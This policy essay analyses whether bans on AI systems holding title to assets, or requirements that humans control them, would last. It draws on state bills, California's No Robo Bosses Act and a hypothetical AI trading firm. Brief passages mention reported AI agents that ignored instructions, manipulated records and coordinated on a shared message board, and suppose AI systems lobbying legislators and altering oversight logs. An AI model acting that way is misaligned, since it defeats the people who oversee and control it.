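Lawmakers can limit AI asset authority in two ways. A title ban stops an AI system from owning anything in its own name, as the bills in Ohio and Missouri would. A human-control requirement lets software manage assets as long as a person keeps real power over them. A title ban has a good chance of lasting, mainly because a company can hold the assets instead, so few people would gain from repeal. A human-control requirement would restrict much more and would face stronger commercial pressure, with less to protect it.

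No state seems to have a general requirement that humans control assets, but California has passed a human-control requirement for firing people. Its No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027, applies when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A person must then corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel records or interviews. If they can't, the employer may not use the system's output. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that merely approving the decision is not enough.

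The table scores both limits on the six features used for the older restrictions.

| Feature | Title ban | Human-control requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Partly, through banks and brokers | Only in licensed professions and industries |
| Organised beneficiaries | No | Partly, where the rule saves jobs |
| Several consents | Yes | No |
| Lawful substitute | Yes, almost complete and almost free | Yes, a person who approves everything |
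| Two-part test | No, but most breaches are easy to see | Needed, and hard to apply |
| Renewed public reason | Partly | Yes |

### Who could lose a licence

An airline that breaks the ownership rule can lose its certificate. An AI system has no licence to lose, and a fine has little effect on something that can't own money. A ban on AI systems holding title therefore has to be enforced against others, such as a bank that opens an account in the system's name and could lose its licence. This works less well for crypto wallets, because nobody needs permission to hold one.

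Limits are easier to enforce in professions that already require a licence. Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), which became law in April, bars any "nonhuman entity" from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, and bars AI agents from using titles such as "Doctor" and "RN". Practising medicine or nursing without a licence was already illegal, so Delaware didn't need a new system of inspection.

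The Delaware law does not limit how far a licensed doctor may rely on software. "This bill does not ban AI in healthcare," its sponsor Cindy Romer said, according to Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026). A doctor who accepts every recommendation from an AI system still complies. A clinic that let an AI agent run its business side would also comply. Investors in management services organizations (MSOs) came to influence medical practices through the business side.

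California's newer laws go further. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports. A lawyer who could lose their licence and career has a good reason to refuse when an employer wants AI to do the work. A company that invests its own money often employs nobody who needs a licence to do so, so a legislature that wanted the same protection for AI-managed assets would first have to create one.

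### Who would pay to defend the rule

Delaware's law passed 38 to 0 in the House and 20 to 0 in the Senate, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026). Nurses and doctors had an obvious interest in protecting their titles. The nurses' association also gave a public reason, that patients should know whether they are talking to a person.

Hospitals supported the bill too, although they might one day save money by replacing staff with software. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026) reports that their lobby group sees AI as a way to cut administrative work and believes the law allows that. The hospitals therefore didn't have to give up any use of AI they were planning. Their support would be less certain if AI systems could do most of a nurse's job at a fraction of the cost.

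No comparable group backs a title ban, because nobody's income depends on keeping AI systems from owning land. The witness list for the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) includes no bank, insurer or union at two hearings in November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, opposed it.

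Business groups have mostly objected to other parts of these bills. TechNet complained that Ohio's definition of AI was too broad and that its liability rules posed "an existential risk" for developers (Ohio Capital Journal, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). In March 2026 the Missouri Chamber of Commerce testified against a bill that would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers, and would make the systems' owners responsible for any harm. The Chamber cited unclear language, lost investment and a possible conflict with President Trump's order against burdensome state AI laws (Didonna, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, 2026).

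At the same hearing, fourteen people supported a narrower bill to stop companies from advertising AI as a therapist, and nobody opposed it. Social workers spoke in favor of it, and it threatened few other businesses.

Another Missouri bill would have denied AI systems personhood and set rules on elections, healthcare and chatbots. *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), testimony from the technology trade group NetChoice, criticizes the bill's liability rules, chatbot duties and deadlines but does not mention ownership. A House committee killed the bill unanimously in May, the Columbia Missourian reported. Because the bill covered so much else, the vote is weak evidence of how a ban on AI systems holding title to assets would fare by itself.

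A human-control requirement can attract commercial defenders because it creates a role that a person must fill. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, but had to accept a narrower bill than it wanted because the governor had vetoed a 2025 version that also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, has set up a task force to campaign for AI rules in the states.

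These unions are unlikely to put the same effort into rules about assets. PYMNTS reports that the Teamsters are backing a Massachusetts bill that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. That would protect about one job per vehicle on the road. A similar rule for AI systems that hold assets might protect few jobs, because one person could oversee a system that manages a billion dollars.

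Banks tried for decades to keep commercial companies out of banking, but they are not campaigning to stop AI agents from moving money. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that two bank associations asked for federal guidance that is voluntary and does not favour any technology. A bank lobby group's head of policy said in American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* that banks would be involved "whether we like it or not". Payment companies are keener, and they earn fees on a purchase whether a person or an agent decides on it. The chief executive of American Express focused a shareholder letter on agents that transact for customers, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table in debates over AI agent*.

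Insurers have restrained AI without asking for a law. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the wording. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* explains that insurers can't price a risk with almost no history of losses. An owner without cover may be slower to delegate to an AI system. But once insurers had learnt to price the risk, they would have little reason to defend a legal limit on delegation, because they could earn premiums by covering it.

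### How many bodies would have to agree

An AI system could own property throughout the United States only if every state treated it as a person or Congress required them to. If one state let an AI system own a warehouse, a neighbouring state could still refuse to register land in the system's name. This protects the bar on AI ownership even in states that have never passed an exclusion statute.

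Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state where a company is incorporated sets the rules for who may run it, so one permissive state could let AI systems run companies that do business everywhere, unless other states passed laws to prevent it. Limits on foreign ownership of airlines are better protected, because air treaties discourage any one country from dropping its limit.

The federal government could also remove state limits in one step. Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 he called on Congress to overturn them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* notes that the order did not address personhood. A rule requiring companies to keep people in charge of their software would be a more natural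 target than a ban on AI personhood, since it would cost businesses more.

### What the rules leave open

The obvious substitute for AI ownership is a company that owns the assets while an AI system manages them. One Missouri bill would have written this into law by attributing any assets associated with an AI system to people or organisations, according to Legilist's *SB 1474* (2026). A ban on AI ownership does secure the owner's legal right to take the assets back, which could matter a great deal if the system began to misbehave, provided the owner noticed and could reach the money.

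An owner may be able to delegate control just by sharing a password. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that when a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the agent's transfers, even those the consumer did not intend. Credit card rules leave more room to dispute a purchase, for example if the goods never arrive. Putting the risk on the owner discourages careless delegation, but it also means the owner needs no special legal structure to delegate.

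The cheapest way around a human-control requirement is to employ a person who approves whatever the system recommends. California tried to prevent this by requiring corroborating evidence. An employer could still argue that it did not have to corroborate anything because it did not rely "primarily" on the system.

### Whether anyone could see a breach

An official can check compliance with a ban on AI systems holding title by reading the name on a deed, share register or bank account. This doesn't work for a crypto wallet, whose address need not be linked to anyone's name, but most assets of value appear in some register.

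Registers don't record who controls an asset. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that the two associations asked for guides to help banks identify the AI agent behind a transaction, its powers and the records it leaves. They probably asked because banks can't yet do this. A bank that doesn't know whether a person or an agent ordered a payment can't help a regulator count the payments that no person approved.

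Software could make control easier to study than it was in the airline cases, where regulators had to infer influence from loan agreements and appointments. A log can record every recommendation, how long a person looked at each one and how often they rejected them. This helps only if the AI system cannot alter the log.

### Whether events keep renewing the reason

Sponsors of AI exclusion statutes mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software, a goal that appeals to both parties. In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

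But a state doesn't need an ownership law to stop companies from blaming their software. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). If other states copied this rule, it would remove much of the reason sponsors gave for banning AI systems from holding title.

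Recent incidents make a stronger case for human control. Fasken mentions reports of AI agents that ignored instructions, manipulated records and coordinated through a shared message board. An agent doesn't need to own anything to do these things. Public opinion also favors human control, at least in general terms. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, on a union website, reports that 79 percent of voters oppose using AI without meaningful human oversight. Some support for oversight might fade if it made services slower or more expensive.

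### A trading business under three rules

Suppose an investor wants an AI system to trade with $10 million of her money. She expects it to make 2,000 trades a day and earn $800,000 a year.

If the only rule bars AI systems from holding title to assets, a person can form a company, open a brokerage account in its name and give an AI system access. The company owns everything, so she has complied. The system can still trade, reinvest the profits and pay for more computing power, as it could without the ban. She can close the account if she dislikes the results, but the rule does not require her to review them.

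Now add an actual-control test. She hires a manager for $200,000 a year, a quarter of the expected profit, to approve each trade. In an eight-hour day he would have:

28,800 seconds ÷ 2,000 trades = 14.4 seconds per trade

If the person approving an AI system's trade has time to press a button but not to form his own view of the trade, a regulator who judged him the way the Department of Transportation judged airline owners would probably conclude that the system was in control.

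California's approach to dismissals would also work badly for trading. If the manager had to find independent evidence for every trade, the business could make only a few each day. The rule might even cover ordinary trading software, which has placed orders for decades without anyone approving each one. TechNet would then be right to fear that a broad definition could catch "any data-driven or rules-based software."

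A more practical test would be whether the manager controls the system as a whole. The regulator could ask whether he sets the maximum loss, chooses which assets the system may trade, and can stop it and withdraw the money without its cooperation. If the broker rather than the AI system enforces a $500,000 loss limit, the manager can limit the investor's losses without understanding each trade. He might still miss trades that harm other people, such as attempts to manipulate prices.

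Under a licensing rule, the investor would need permission before she gave an AI system this much control. The regulator could require the loss limit, a way to stop the system from outside, records held by someone else and enough capital to pay for mistakes. If brokers could not open accounts for unlicensed systems, most people would have to apply for a licence. The investor could lose hers for removing a safeguard, even before anyone had lost money. A requirement to buy insurance would be harder to meet, and if insurers would not sell it, the rule would in effect be a ban.

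A licence also needs a threshold, or everyone whose savings app buys and sells automatically would have to apply. The investor could avoid a $1 million threshold by splitting her money among 11 companies with about $909,000 each. The regulator would therefore have to add together the assets of all companies that have the same owner or use the same system.

| Rule | What the investor has to do | Cheapest way round it |
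|---|---|---|
| Title ban | Form a company | None needed |
| Title ban with an actual-control test | Keep a person who can limit and stop the system | Hire a manager who never uses those powers |
| Licence | Get permission and follow its conditions | Split the money, or trade with a crypto wallet |

The manager's salary would matter much less to a large firm. It would take a quarter of an $800,000 profit but only 0.25 percent of an $80 million profit. Large firms might come to like a human-control requirement or a licence that their smaller competitors could not afford. That would give them a reason to defend the rule, and no one has such a reason to defend a title ban. The resulting loss of competition would harm the public. James Comer, the congressman investigating Delaware's plan for AI-run companies, has raised a similar concern about regulatory capture there.

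### Where the older cases are a poor guide

Regulators can easily find an airline because it needs aircraft, crews and landing slots. But companies cost almost nothing to create, so someone with an AI agent could set up a hundred and abandon any that attracted attention. A regulator can respond by controlling something scarcer, such as access to bank and brokerage accounts, and by tracing companies to whoever controls them, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does when it counts foreign votes. Neither method works well for crypto, because an agent can create new addresses for free.

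Delegation can also grow without any transaction for a regulator to review. Virgin America had to apply for a certificate before it could fly, but a company can expand an AI agent's authority just by changing the software's settings. It might let the agent approve payments of up to $100 in January, $1,000 in June and $50,000 the following year, simply because nothing had gone wrong. By the end, the agent may control most of the company's spending.

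Periodic reviews would catch some of this. Airlines have one about every five years, which is probably too infrequent for AI systems. A legislature could also require companies to report when software alone approves more than half of their spending by value. Some companies would stop at 49 percent, as investors have often done with ownership caps, or have an employee approve the rest without reading it. Even so, regulators would learn from the reports where delegation was growing fastest.

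The profits at stake may be larger than in the older cases. In the earlier illustration, repeal would have added only 40 to what a workaround already gave the investor, too little to justify a campaign. Suppose AI makes ownership worth 1,000 and the workaround 700, ten times as much as before, while the workaround still costs 10 to set up. Repeal would then add:

1,000 − (700 − 10) = 310

With an even chance of success, a campaign would now be worth 155. It still costs 30, so the investor would pay for it.

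This objection is weak against a title ban, because an investor can get nearly everything she wants by forming a company, and repeal would add little however large the profits. It is much stronger against a human-control requirement. The main reply is that the requirement's defenders would also have more to lose, particularly workers whose jobs depend on the requirement. The size of the profits is also uncertain. Morgan Stanley estimates that nearly half of online shoppers will delegate purchases to AI agents by 2030, but people may be slower to hand over their savings.

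AI systems might also do some of the lobbying themselves. They could write thousands of different letters to legislators overnight, which foreign airlines couldn't do even with hired lobbyists. Mancur Olson's theory is that small groups win because large numbers of people are hard to organise, but copies of an AI system may be much easier to organise.

For now, the companies that make and sell AI are a more immediate source of pressure. The AFL-CIO, which opposes them on this issue, accuses the largest technology companies of a "multimillion-dollar lobbying blitz" against AI rules. A title ban helps slightly, because any money an AI system spent on politics would legally belong to a person or company that the law could require to disclose it. AI could also help both sides, since defenders of the rules can use it to write letters and analyse bills.

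### Whether regulated permission is safer than a ban

Supporters of Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) argue that people will evade a ban, so it is better to permit AI-run businesses under supervision. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the aim is to settle who is liable when something goes wrong. "We're not trying to shield liability," she has said, according to WHYY. The investor Mark Cuban gave a more commercial reason, "First to market makes a killing," when he urged governors to let AI agents incorporate, TechRadar reports.

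Critics reply that special rules and no rules are not the only options, because the law could keep AI systems inside companies run by people. Christopher Bruner, a law professor, told WHYY that he saw "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that AI-governed companies might cause.

The older cases give some support to regulated permission. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) let Ford own an industrial loan company (ILC) but required it to put in $1.5 billion, and the FCC examined each large foreign investor in Paramount. Both agencies could impose conditions because the applicants could not proceed without their approval. Delaware has less power to impose conditions through its trial, because a developer can stay out and run the same AI agent inside an ordinary company.

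Licensing AI systems to control assets makes more sense than allowing them to own assets. Few people have a reason to evade a ban on AI ownership, so allowing ownership under supervision would do little to reduce evasion. Many businesses would want to evade a strict human-control requirement, and a licence they could realistically obtain might keep more of them under supervision. Its success would depend on whether banks and brokers refused to serve unlicensed systems, and on how much business AI agents could do in cryptocurrency without banks or brokers.
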